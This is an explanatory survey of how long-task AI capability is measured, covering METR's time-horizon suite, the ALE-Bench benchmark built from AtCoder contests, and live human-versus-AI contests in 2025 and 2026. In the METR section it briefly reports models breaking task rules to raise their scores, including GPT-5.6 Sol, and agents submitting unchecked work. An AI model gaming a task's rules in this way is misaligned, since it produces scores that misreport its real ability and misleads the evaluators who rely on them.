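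Records of failed runs are better evidence of persistence than the time horizon is. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in only two. But o1 gave up or submitted unchecked work in 16, twice as many as GPT-4. The comparison isn't quite fair to o1, because its failures came from harder tasks. Still, it suggests that agents got better at recovering from mistakes before they became good at persisting to the end of a task.

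### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. In January 2026, it expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of these, and the lengths of the others are estimates.

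The change of tasks altered some models' time horizons substantially. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. As a result of these changes, the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, though the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

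METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already calls the larger suite "nearly saturated". Saturation on an ordinary benchmark means that the best models all score close to the maximum, but on METR's suite it also makes the time-horizon estimates very uncertain, because the models fail too few tasks to set an upper limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20.

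Failures on very easy tasks can raise the estimate of a model's 50% horizon. METR tested this by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. To allow for the few real failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve has to slope gently, which also keeps the predicted success rate high on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper, and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

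The RE-Bench tasks had a large effect as well. When METR excluded every publicly described task, including all five from RE-Bench, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. METR thinks Opus 4.6's scores are genuine, not the result of having seen the tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR points out that the model is unusually good at optimization tasks in general. If METR is right, success on score-maximization tasks can overstate how well a model does on other long tasks, even after METR has converted the scores to pass/fail results.

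By May, METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model's time horizon is longer than that, the suite can give only a lower bound on it.

Kwa and colleagues found that models sometimes broke the rules of a RE-Bench task to improve their scores, though not often enough to affect the results much. Rule-breaking mattered far more in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's time-horizon estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted the rule-breaking runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Researchers reporting raw benchmark scores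 would also have to decide how to treat such runs, though a single run would not usually change the result as much.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers could take the time off to do it.

### What critics and METR agree on

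*How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, criticizes the suite for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models' horizons had fallen that year. The topics of these tasks were public, and many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A company that trained its model on similar material could therefore raise the model's horizon, perhaps without intending to. The post also notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of only 59 minutes even though it succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long. It had failed all six tasks between two and four hours long.

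The post also suggests that the exponential trend might be a product of the logistic curve. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves give the same trend. The employee attributed the trend to METR's task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' raw success rates have risen roughly in a straight line. This answers the point about the curve well but doesn't address the concern about the 14 tasks. One of the METR paper's main authors agreed that the small number and limited range of tasks were among the main reasons for caution.

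Another commenter noted that Opus 4.5 succeeded on about 75% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 on 70% and o3 on 66%, yet the time horizon of Opus 4.5 was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. The advance looks small in success rate but large in time horizon. Measuring in human time makes sense if each doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily with task length outside that range. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

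*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the confidence intervals are too wide to separate models that plainly differ. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude was clearly more capable. But the overlap is weaker evidence of a tie than it looks because, as Kwa and colleagues explain, much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and an unusually hard selection would lower every model's horizon together. One model could therefore beat another on almost any selection even though their intervals overlapped.

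That defence works for comparisons but not for the horizons themselves. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors said they had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The author still stood by the long-run trend, because an error of that size matters little when horizons have grown from seconds to hours. It matters a great deal, however, to someone choosing between two current models.

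Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects more broadly that the tasks are unrealistic. METR's own data partly support this. Kwa and colleagues rated their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear scoring, irreversible mistakes and no way to check one's answer. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. However, success rates had risen about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others. The objection applies at least as strongly to score-maximization tasks, since an agent that can measure its own score has the kind of feedback that real work often lacks.

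### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's current view that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The update adds tasks far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months.

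METR also added tasks without automatic scoring. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. RE-Bench scores and time horizons would not have revealed this weakness, because both depend on tasks that a program can grade.

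In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member also doubts that the time-horizon concept still works for projects that take several weeks. A typical one-hour task, such as finding out why a test fails, is nearly impossible to divide among several people. Larger projects often can be divided, so a team of agents might finish one by completing many short pieces in parallel. This would show that the agents could split up the work and combine the results, but not that any of them could sustain a single line of work for weeks.

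## ALE-Bench: forty AtCoder optimization contests as an AI benchmark

In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI worked with AtCoder to turn 40 past contests into a benchmark, ALE-Bench. AtCoder's contests already produce human results, whereas METR had to pay people to attempt its long tasks. About 1,000 people enter each contest, including some optimization professionals, and the long contests last one to two weeks. The benchmark's creators, Imajuku and colleagues, say that its problems require long-horizon reasoning and that comparisons will remain meaningful after AI systems overtake the best people.

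### One submission per problem

The contests took place between March 2021 and April 2025. Twenty-three were short, nearly all of them four hours, and 17 were long, lasting 199 to 367 hours. The problems include routing, packing, scheduling and puzzles. One of the short contests, ahc006, is a food delivery problem.

An agent works on each problem in a timed session as long as the original contest. It can read the problem, run its program on test cases and look at a picture of what the program did. Every run on the 50 public cases returns a score for each case. The agent can also create as many new cases as it likes with the contest's own generator. It can submit only one program, which ends the session and then runs on the private cases that decided the original contest.

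An ALE-Bench agent gets no feedback from the private cases. This is stricter than the original rules for short contests, which gave people a score on the deciding cases after every submission. The agent can still overfit to the 50 public cases, though a careful agent would notice by testing its program on new inputs. It also can't see the live leaderboard, which some contestants use to guess what kind of method the leaders have found.

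The private evaluation runs on Amazon cloud machines with the same type of processor as AtCoder's, because a faster machine can run more annealing steps in two seconds. When Gideoni and colleagues ran ALE-Bench problems on their own computers, they had to adjust the time limits, and they warn against comparing their scores with those from other set-ups.

ALE-Bench also has a "lite" version with ten problems, which an AtCoder contest administrator chose for variety and fairly high difficulty. Scores on the lite version are lower. The same four-hour runs of OpenAI's o4-mini-high average 1,520 on the full set and 1,411 on the lite one, so results from the two versions are not interchangeable.

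### How a rank becomes a performance

To compare results across contests, Imajuku and colleagues work out where a program's private score would have ranked among the contest's human entrants. They convert that rank into a "performance", the number AtCoder gives its human contestants, usually between 0 and 3,500.

The conversion works much like Elo ratings in chess. In a simplified version with the chess constants, the performance X of someone who finishes in place r is the solution of

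Σ 1/(1 + 10^((X − Rᵢ)/400)) = r − ½

where Rᵢ is the rating of each other entrant. Each term is the chance that this entrant beats someone rated X, so the left side is the number of people expected to finish ahead. Suppose 999 opponents all have a rating of 1,200. First place is then worth about 2,520, second 2,330, tenth 2,010, hundredth 1,580 and 500th 1,200. Moving from second to first earns about as much as moving from 250th to hundredth would, whatever the difference in raw score. ALE-Bench doesn't solve the equation for each agent. It takes the performance that goes with the agent's rank in the original results.

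An agent's 40 performances can be combined as a plain average or as an AtCoder rating, which gives high results much more weight than low ones. AtCoder designed the rating this way to encourage people to take risks and to enter contests they expected to do badly in. An agent that takes every problem doesn't need that encouragement, and the rating makes an erratic agent look better than it is. If one agent has a performance of 1,500 on every problem and another has 2,500 on half and 500 on the rest, their averages are equal but the second has a much higher rating. A measure that favours high results also tends to rise with the number of attempts, as best-of-N does.

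After four hours on each problem, o4-mini-high had a rating of 2,104, which put it in the top 11.8% of AtCoder's users, but its average performance of 1,520 put it in the top 22.3%. People rated between 2,050 and 2,150 exceed a performance of 1,600 in 56.2% of their contests. The model did so on 32.5% of the problems, about the same rate as people rated between 1,600 and 1,700. Yet it passed 2,400 on 5% of the problems, slightly more often than people in its own rating band, who do so in 4% of contests. Imajuku and colleagues conclude that the rating overstates what the model can do, and they recommend using the average together with the distribution of results. Part of the difference may come from the number of contests, since people in that band had entered 27 on average, compared with the model's 40.

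The average has its own weakness, because one faulty program can lower it sharply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote programs that used 1.98 seconds of a two-second limit. A few exceeded the limit on some private cases, and a single such failure voids the whole submission. Gemini's two lowest performances were 123 and −70, and without them its average would have been 1,422 instead of 1,352. The penalty is fair, since AtCoder's contestants face it too, but it measures caution more than skill at optimization.

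### The 2025 results

Imajuku and colleagues first tested 22 models without letting them improve a working program. Each model had up to five attempts to write one that compiled and followed the rules. OpenAI's o3-high did best, with an average of 1,044, against 1,260 for human contestants. No model reached 2,000 on any problem.

Four models then had four hours per problem. After each program, the model received its public scores and wrote a summary of what it had tried. It started the next version with only that summary, its best program and its latest one, so the summary served as its memory. DeepSeek-R1 often failed to write a summary and lost track of its earlier work. At the end, the program with the highest public score became the submission.

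| Average performance | Short contests, first working program | Short contests, four hours | Long contests, first working program | Long contests, four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 779 | 1,293 | 755 | 1,114 |
| o4-mini-high | 866 | 1,677 | 808 | 1,307 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 938 | 1,389 | 688 | 1,301 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 713 | 1,268 | 822 | 1,155 |

Every model gained more than 400 points overall, and o4-mini-high gained 679. But in four hours it could also write more than 100 programs and keep the best, so some of the gain comes from best-of-N selection. Imajuku and colleagues did not test how well the best of 100 independent first attempts would have done. On one short contest, ahc041, the public score of o4-mini-high rose through most of the run while its code grew longer, which suggests that it was building on earlier work. On the long contest ahc045, its score hardly changed.

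OpenHands, a general-purpose harness, did much worse than this simple loop. With it, o4-mini-high averaged 918 on the full set and cost $2.32 per problem instead of $7.17. Imajuku and colleagues infer from the low costs that the agent often quit early. The prompt may have contributed, because it included an instruction to finish if the agent thought it had done its best.

Sakana AI also built a specialised harness, ALE-Agent, and tested three versions of it on the lite set with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The base version repeatedly revised one program and averaged 1,167. The second version added advice about standard techniques, such as how to choose the changes that simulated annealing tries, and gave the model three turns to carry out each idea. It averaged 1,264. The full version added a search that, in each round, took the most promising program so far, asked for 30 different revisions in parallel,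 and tested each on 50 cases. This raised the average to 1,879, in the top 6.8% of people.

The rise from 1,167 to 1,879 came with a thirteenfold increase in spending, from $7.64 per problem for the base version to $100.33 for the full one. Dividing by the cost per response gives about 67 responses for the base version and nearly 900 for the full one. At three responses per revision and 30 revisions per round, 900 responses are enough for about ten rounds. The full version, which scored best, thus searched widely but made a fairly short chain of successive improvements, while the base version worked in a single line for 67 responses. The wide search might still do better at an equal budget, but its effect can't be separated from that of the extra spending using the published figures.

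The second step also looks less solid when the contests are split by type. The advice raised the average on the five short problems from 1,121 to 1,448 and lowered it on the five long ones from 1,213 to 1,079. Imajuku and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and a single long problem, ahc027, accounts for two-thirds of the fall. The split is therefore weak evidence that advice about annealing helps with one kind of problem and distracts from another, though that is plausible.

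*ALE-Bench* argues that 40 problems are enough because ups and downs within a long run average out. That may be true of one run, but it doesn't address the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. The 40 performances of o4-mini-high range from 791 to 2,545, with a standard deviation of about 410, so its average has a standard error of about 65. Comparing two models on the same problems removes some of this uncertainty. The problem is worse on the lite set, which has only ten problems. *KAPSO* (2026) reports an average of 1,909.4 on that set for its agent, 30 points more than ALE-Agent and at slightly lower cost. A 300-point change on one problem would produce that lead, and ALE-Agent's results range from 1,189 to 2,880. *KAPSO* warns that so few contests may introduce noise.

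### Two-week problems in four hours

After four hours, all four models in the table did better on short contests than on long ones. ALE-Agent had a larger gap than any of them, scoring 2,285 on short contests and 1,474 on long ones. Human contestants average about the same on both, 1,252 on short contests and 1,257 on long ones. Imajuku and colleagues take the AI systems' gap as a sign that AI still has trouble matching the more sophisticated solutions people find over a week or two.

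But all of these runs stopped after four hours, even on problems for which people had between 199 and 367 hours. People spend some of a long contest sleeping and at work, and an agent writes code faster than they do. Still, the agents had only 1% to 2% of the contest's length. Their lower scores are what one would expect if they improved as steadily as people but stopped sooner.

First attempts showed no such gap, as the first working C++ program averaged 664 on short contests and 672 on long ones across all 22 models. Casual entrants probably fill the lower half of both kinds of contest, so a basic program overtakes them equally easily in either. Climbing further in a long contest means overtaking people who kept working for days. Three of the four models gained less from four hours of refinement on long problems than on short ones. Gemini was the exception, and its two timeouts, both on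 short problems, only partly explain this.

The type of problem may also be a cause. According to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, ALE-Agent did well on problems that suit simulated annealing and struggled on those where the contestant has to run experiments to study how a program behaves. The six problems on which o4-mini-high passed 2,000 all came from short contests and suited annealing. All four models except GPT-4.1 mini passed 2,400 on ahc006, whose standard solution is the kind of annealing described earlier.

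Speed gives models an advantage in short contests. Sakana AI estimates that in four hours a person revises a program a dozen times at most, while a model makes about 100 revisions and ALE-Agent makes hundreds or thousands. The advantage shrinks in a two-week contest because people have time to try many more ideas. A good result in a four-hour contest may therefore be due more to the number of revisions than to persistence.

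One way to test whether ALE-Bench measures sustained work is to run the same agent on the 17 long problems for four hours and then for the full contest. The 2025 experiments don't make this comparison, but the benchmark allows it because the session clock for those problems is set to the original contest length. If the agent's score kept improving for several days and ended higher than the best of many separate four-hour runs, the benchmark would have measured sustained work.

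### Old contests in the training data

Imajuku and colleagues looked for signs that models had learned from the published problems and solutions by plotting each model's performance against contest date. A model that had memorised solutions should do worse on contests held after its training data ended, but they saw no notable change at that date for any model.

The check could easily have missed a moderate effect. If five of the 40 contests came after a model's cutoff, and its results varied as much as those of o4-mini-high, the average over those five would have a standard error of about 180 points. The check also can't be used on models whose training data run past April 2025, because the set has no later contests.

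To check for copying, an AtCoder organiser who knew the leading solutions read all 12 programs that had reached a performance of 2,000 in the four-hour runs. None resembled a human entry closely enough to suggest plagiarism. An expert can recognise a borrowed idea in rewritten code, which the similarity program used for MLE-bench cannot do. But 12 programs is a small sample, and a model, like a person, can legitimately learn that annealing works on a certain kind of problem from published solutions. Like old Kaggle competitions, the older contests may also have become easier.

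### Above first place

If ALE-Bench converts ranks against a fixed human field into performances, two programs that both beat every person get the same performance. AI systems have already done this on one problem, ahc039, a four-hour contest in which each program has two seconds to draw a polygon with horizontal and vertical sides that meets certain conditions. Wizwand's *Heuristic Competitive Programming on AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039*, a tracker of published results, lists the raw scores. The last column gives the rank each AI system would have had among the human entrants.

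| Entry | Raw score | Rank against people |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleTES | 567,503 | 1 |
| TTT-Discover | 567,057 | 1 |
| First human | 566,997 | – |
| ShinkaEvolve | 558,026 | 2 |
| Second human | 557,212 | – |
| Third human | 554,334 | – |
| Fourth human | 552,933 | – |
| ALE-Agent | 550,647 | 5 |
| Fifth human | 549,746 | – |

SimpleTES beat the best human by 506 points and TTT-Discover did so by 60, but ALE-Bench would give both the same performance value. A system that scored 600,000 would get that value too. Converting scores to performance values also loses detail below first place. ShinkaEvolve could gain almost 9,000 points and still rank second, whereas ALE-Agent needs only about 2,300 more to move from fifth to fourth.

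Raw scores show the differences again, but some are too small to mean much. TTT-Discover beat the best human by an average of 0.4 points per case on the 150 private cases, with scores of about 3,780 per case. The order could well change on another 150 cases from the same generator. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), which describes TTT-Discover, reports that the system picked its best program using locally generated cases before submitting it to AtCoder, so the lead at least didn't come from choosing by private score.

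Other researchers already compare raw scores on this problem. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), published in November, gave coding agents different sets of values and let them improve their own programs. The agent with values of openness beat the first-place human on the 150 private cases and finished slightly below the best AI results, a difference that ranks could not have shown. The popularity of ahc039 is a reason for caution, because progress on a problem that researchers keep returning to may not carry over to the other 39. It was also ALE-Agent's best problem in 2025 by a wide margin, and ShinkaEvolve started from ALE-Agent's program.

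Imajuku and colleagues partly anticipated this, writing that raw scores on individual problems could support leaderboards among AI systems, although the software does not include one. They are therefore right that comparison can continue on most problems, but only with raw scores, not on the performance scale they recommend. On a few problems, the raw scores also have a ceiling. In ahc016, each case is scored as the program's result divided by the best result anyone achieved on that case, so an agent with the best result on every case gets the maximum regardless of its margin. In ahc025, the score for each case is a rank. Distinguishing two agents that both reach the maximum would require comparing their underlying results on each case.

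The average over 40 problems takes longer to reach its ceiling than performance on any single problem, because a model that ranks first on one problem can still improve on the rest. But first place is no longer rare for AI systems. Sakana AI reports that ALE-Agent won a live contest with 804 entrants, and an OpenAI system beat every finalist in an exhibition at the 2026 AtCoder finals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. The human ranks also understate what the best people can do, because they reflect only what contestants managed during the contest. People often beat the winning score afterwards when they keep working on the problem.

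Adding AI systems to the field would make room at the top of the scale again, but every strong newcomer would then lower the ranks of the others, much as adding a solver can change a performance profile. Comparing agents with a strong specialised program may work better. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) tests agents on two classical problems, the travelling salesman problem and a form of factory scheduling, for which researchers have spent decades building such programs. The numerical gap between an agent's results and the program's can keep changing after the agent overtakes it. Newly invented contest problems have no strong existing solver, so they can't be scored this way.

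### The current leaderboard, and accepted or not

The official leaderboard no longer uses four-hour runs. In the version of 21 March 2026, Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025) takes 15 programs from a model for the smallest budget and keeps the one with the median score on 50 local cases. Using the median prevents one lucky program from setting the result, as it could in best-of-15. Larger budgets let the model refine its work. A conference poster by Imajuku and colleagues lists the budgets as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Even the largest budget is far below the 100 or so programs of the 2025 runs, so the leaderboard compares models after modest revision. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, republishes the results and shows average performance by default.

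A Stanford measurement database has ALE-Bench results for 102 models at five refinement budgets, but it records only whether each program was accepted. AtCoder accepts a program if it compiles, stays within its limits and prints a valid answer, regardless of how good the answer is. For ahc006, a program could take the first 50 orders on the list and carry them out one at a time, crossing the city for each. Its route would be about 54,000 units long and would score around 180,000 points over the 100 instances. The nearest-stop heuristic scored 1.46 million and the leaders more than 2 million, yet all of these programs are accepted.

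By this measure, ALE-Bench looks saturated. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.1 Thinking both have a perfect score of 1, two more models have 0.995, and the 36th model on the list still has 0.915. The order is also odd, with the 2025 model o4-mini-high (0.98) ahead of GPT-5.5 at its highest setting (0.975) and Claude Fable 5 (0.96). Forty problems at five budgets make 200 results per model, so o4-mini-high had four programs rejected, GPT-5.5 five and Claude Fable 5 eight. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The measure may also penalise ambitious programs, since one that anneals until just before the time limit is more likely to exceed it than one that prints a poor answer at once.

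*Evolving Excellence* (2025) also reduced results to pass or fail when it tested Artemis, a system that automatically improves the prompts of AI agents. Its main measure on ALE-Bench was the share of problems on which a program passed every test case, although it also computed average performance. Optimizing prompts for this pass rate rewards programs that never crash, but does not reward better solutions, such as shorter routes.

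A pass mark need not lose this much. The four-hour results from 2025 show what happens when the mark moves up the performance scale.

| Share of problems at or above | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 42.5% | 17.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| o4-mini-high | 100% | 87.5% | 32.5% | 15% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 62.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.5% | 50% | 15% | 5% | 2.5% |

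At a threshold of 400, GPT-4.1 mini ties with o4-mini-high, although its average is 303 points lower. At 1,200, the difference between them is clear. At 2,400, Gemini ties with o4-mini-high, but each reaches that level on only two problems, too few to say which is better. A threshold near the middle of the models' results separates them best, so it has to be raised as models improve. If the threshold is acceptance, nearly every current model already passes.

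## Live contests against people: AtCoder and ISUCON, 2025 and 2026

ALE-Bench's problems are old, so a model's training data may cover them. In a live contest, the problem is new to everyone at the start, and people and AI systems work on it at the same time under the same rules. But most such contests have a single problem and happen only once. AI systems came second in the first of five prominent contests between July 2025 and October 2026 and won the other four.

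### Ten hours in Tokyo

Each year AtCoder invites its best contestants to Tokyo for the World Tour Finals. For the 2025 heuristic final, AtCoder (2025) announced an exhibition match called "Humans vs AI" against a system from OpenAI, which also sponsored the event. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), the contest ran for ten hours on 16 July and had one problem, "Group Commands and Wall Planning". The rules required five minutes between submissions, so nobody could make more than about 120. As in its longer contests, AtCoder used new inputs to decide the final ranking.

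The winner was Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives his score as 1,812,272,558,909 and the second-placed OpenAI model's as 1,654,675,725,406. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, the model worked for the whole ten hours without human help. It started strongly, briefly lost the lead and caught up again before Dębiak overtook it at the end.

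Dębiak's score was 9.5% higher than the model's, but how large a lead that is depends on the problem. On the polygon problem ahc039, the best human score was 3.1% above the fifth best, so a 9.5% lead there would have been very large. On the delivery problem ahc006, a program whose routes are typically 4,000 units long would have to shorten them by about 430 units to raise its score by 9.5%. Nobody knows how close 4,000 is to the shortest possible route, so it is unclear how large an improvement that would be.

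The conditions were less equal than the rules suggest. heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that everyone used identical hardware supplied by AtCoder. This presumably refers to the machines that ran the submitted programs, because heise describes the model as comparable to OpenAI's o3, and such a model needs far larger computers to write the programs. Dębiak had hardly slept during three days of contests and described himself as "barely alive" by the end. He still won, but fatigue may have reduced his lead.

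### An agent wins a four-hour contest

Sakana AI's ALE-Agent, the specialised harness from the ALE-Bench experiments, won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 on 14 December 2025, ahead of 804 people. The problem was to plan 500 steps of apple production. Some machines produce apples and others build the machines that produce apples, so early investments compound. A program has to decide which machines to upgrade and in what order.

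Yoichi Iwata, who runs AtCoder's heuristic contests, told Sakana AI that the main difficulty was choosing which series of machines to invest in. Local search handles this choice poorly. For example, switching series might take ten changes, each of which makes the plan worse until the last is in place. If simulated annealing accepts each bad change with a probability of 37%, it accepts all ten in a row about once in 22,000 tries, and it also has to propose the right ten. The problem setters therefore expected contestants to compare many rough plans first, then use annealing to refine the promising ones.

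ALE-Agent's final program also began by building rough plans with a greedy method, which takes the best-looking choice at each step. It randomised the method's settings to vary the plans. A simple greedy method undervalues a machine that is not yet running, because the machine produces nothing now. ALE-Agent added a rule it called "virtual power", which gives such a machine a value before it starts running.

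The annealing that followed made the usual small changes, such as altering one step or swapping two, and three kinds of large change that used the greedy method to rebuild much of the plan at once. A single large change could therefore move the program from one investment strategy to another without passing through ten worse plans. Sakana AI found that the large changes contributed significantly to the final score. A fast simulator and precomputed tables let the program try more changes within its time limit.

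ALE-Agent made 4,773 model calls to write this program, 2,654 to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, or about 20 a minute. It generated several programs at once, summarised what their results suggested, and used the summaries when writing the next ones. The run cost about $1,300, including $1,000 for the models. It used roughly five times as many calls and spent roughly ten times as much on models as the strongest ALE-Agent version did on a typical ALE-Bench problem.

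ALE-Agent made no submission for the first two hours, then immediately took first place in the provisional ranking. It competed for the lead with a contestant called yosupo, regained first place after about two and a half hours and kept it.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem and ranks 24th in the world in these contests, had expected language models to struggle because a good greedy method seemed to require insight from experiments, which Nochide thought models usually lacked. The logs did not show that insight, and people still wrote better greedy methods. Nochide attributed the win to an overwhelming number of trials combined with the models' reasoning, which led to a clever form of annealing that the setters had not anticipated. Iwata said ALE-Agent had previously done well by implementing expected methods effectively, especially in short contests, and had gone beyond that this time.

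Sakana AI says ALE-Agent discovered a novel algorithm. But Iwata pointed out that yosupo's program also used large changes, so at least one person had the central idea in the same four hours. ALE-Agent's advantage seems to have come from its more varied greedy rebuilds, which fits Nochide's view that the number of trials mattered a lot.

We can't tell from the contest whether those trials built on one another. Sakana AI thinks that learning from the summaries was important, as were the number of calls and the optimization knowledge its engineers built in, but it hasn't yet established which contributed most. An obvious test would be to run ALE-Agent on the same problem with the same number of calls but no summaries.

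Sakana AI calculated ALE-Agent's rating over all its contests as 2,592, which would rank it 66th among active users, so one win doesn't make it the best contestant. The agent had entered several contests before this one, and repeated entries are a form of best-of-N. An agent with a 10% chance of winning any given contest has a 65% chance of winning at least one of ten.

### A heuristic final and an algorithm final

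In July 2026, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) offered an extra 600,000 yen to any contestant who finished first and ahead of OpenAI's agent. The contest now lasted two days, with no submissions allowed between 22:00 and 08:00. It kept the five-minute wait and the final test on fresh inputs.

Nobody won the extra prize. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had chosen a problem meant to suit people, yet OpenAI's system won by a wide margin. Dębiak said the system had "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

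His guess is more informative than a percentage because it expresses the lead in human working time, the unit METR uses for task length. AtCoder could test it by letting the finalists keep working on the problem and recording when the first of them passed OpenAI's score.

In the 2025 ALE-Bench experiments, AI systems did worse on long contests than on short ones. A win in a two-day contest makes it less likely that they have a general weakness at long contests, although AtCoder's longest contests last one or two weeks. The result is only roughly comparable with the 2025 final, because the problem, the contest's length and OpenAI's system had all changed. The night break may have helped the finalists recover, but it applied only to submissions. If OpenAI's agent kept testing ideas overnight, it had ten more working hours than anyone who slept.

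The algorithm final took place the next day. It had five problems with exact solutions, and each problem was graded as either solved or unsolved. OpenAI's system solved all five in the seven-hour contest. The Decoder reports that the system scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the highest-scoring person, and that none of the finalists solved problem C or E.

A full mark does not show how much harder the problems could have been before the system failed. The system would have earned the same 8,300 points if it had solved everything in the first hour. Its 4,000-point lead depends on the values the organisers gave the problems, so it does not mean the system was nearly twice as good as the runner-up.

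After two hours, the system had made several failed attempts at problems D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that in tests on earlier contests the system had typically solved everything in under an hour. Dębiak observed that AI had moved past the stage where it either found a solution quickly or was completely helpless.

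A pass/fail problem can therefore be evidence of long effort if it is hard enough and the organisers record when each contestant solves it. Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with no internet access and a small harness for using more computation. Its three hours on problem D could have gone into developing one line of thought or into many separate attempts, one of which finally passed, and the recorded time does not show which. The heuristic final has the same ambiguity, but a system's score there can keep rising after it has beaten every competitor.

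### Tuning a photo service for eight hours

ISUCON is a Japanese contest in making web services faster. The 2026 contest is for teams of one to three people and runs from 10:00 to 18:00 on 31 October, according to the organising committee's brochure for sponsors, *ISUCON2026ご協賛に関する資料* (ISUCON運営委員会, 2026). Each team gets a slow but working service on its own servers and can change almost anything about it.

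The 2026 service was ISUReal, a social network where users must post a photo before they can see their friends' photos. Each team had two servers in Asia, one in Europe and one in America. These regions were partly simulated: all traffic passed through a router that delayed messages between regions by 100 milliseconds and limited their bandwidth. In whywaita (2026), in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, a review by one of the problem's creators, the score is the following sum over the types of user activity:

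score = Σ (successful actions × points per action × regional multiplier)

The multiplier was 1 for Asia and 1.5 for Europe and America. A benchmark program simulated users for about a minute and counted only actions whose results it could confirm. Faster service also attracted more users, because users invited friends for the next simulated day. A user who finished the posting step within a quarter of a second invited two friends, the maximum, while one who took a second invited 1.5 on average and one who took two seconds or more invited nobody. Doubling the service's speed could therefore more than double the score or barely change it, depending on where the delay was.

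The benchmark also checked correctness. Teams' programs had to reject damaged images, for example, and make deleted photos unavailable within five seconds. A program that saved time by showing old data could fail the whole run. These checks are useful in a speed contest because a program can run faster by skipping required work.

Unlike AtCoder, ISUCON had no hidden final test. Teams could run the benchmark repeatedly and saw their score each time. The 662 teams that completed at least one run averaged about 57 runs each.

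The organisers discussed banning AI but left it unrestricted, partly because they could not have enforced a ban and partly because they thought the fastest service should win by whatever means. Many people had already reported that agents could quickly beat the winning scores on past problems. The organisers worried that the contest would come down to who spent the most on agents.

They responded by designing a problem that an agent could not solve from the code alone. It had to examine the running servers to discover the delays between regions, the abusive users in the logs and the mass of old photos. They also left out a traditional ISUCON fault, the "N+1 query", in which a program fetches items from the database one at a time instead of all together, because agents had learned to fix it almost instantly. A model cannot have memorised the answer to a new problem, but if the problem contains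 familiar kinds of fault, the model can still benefit from what it learned from old problems.

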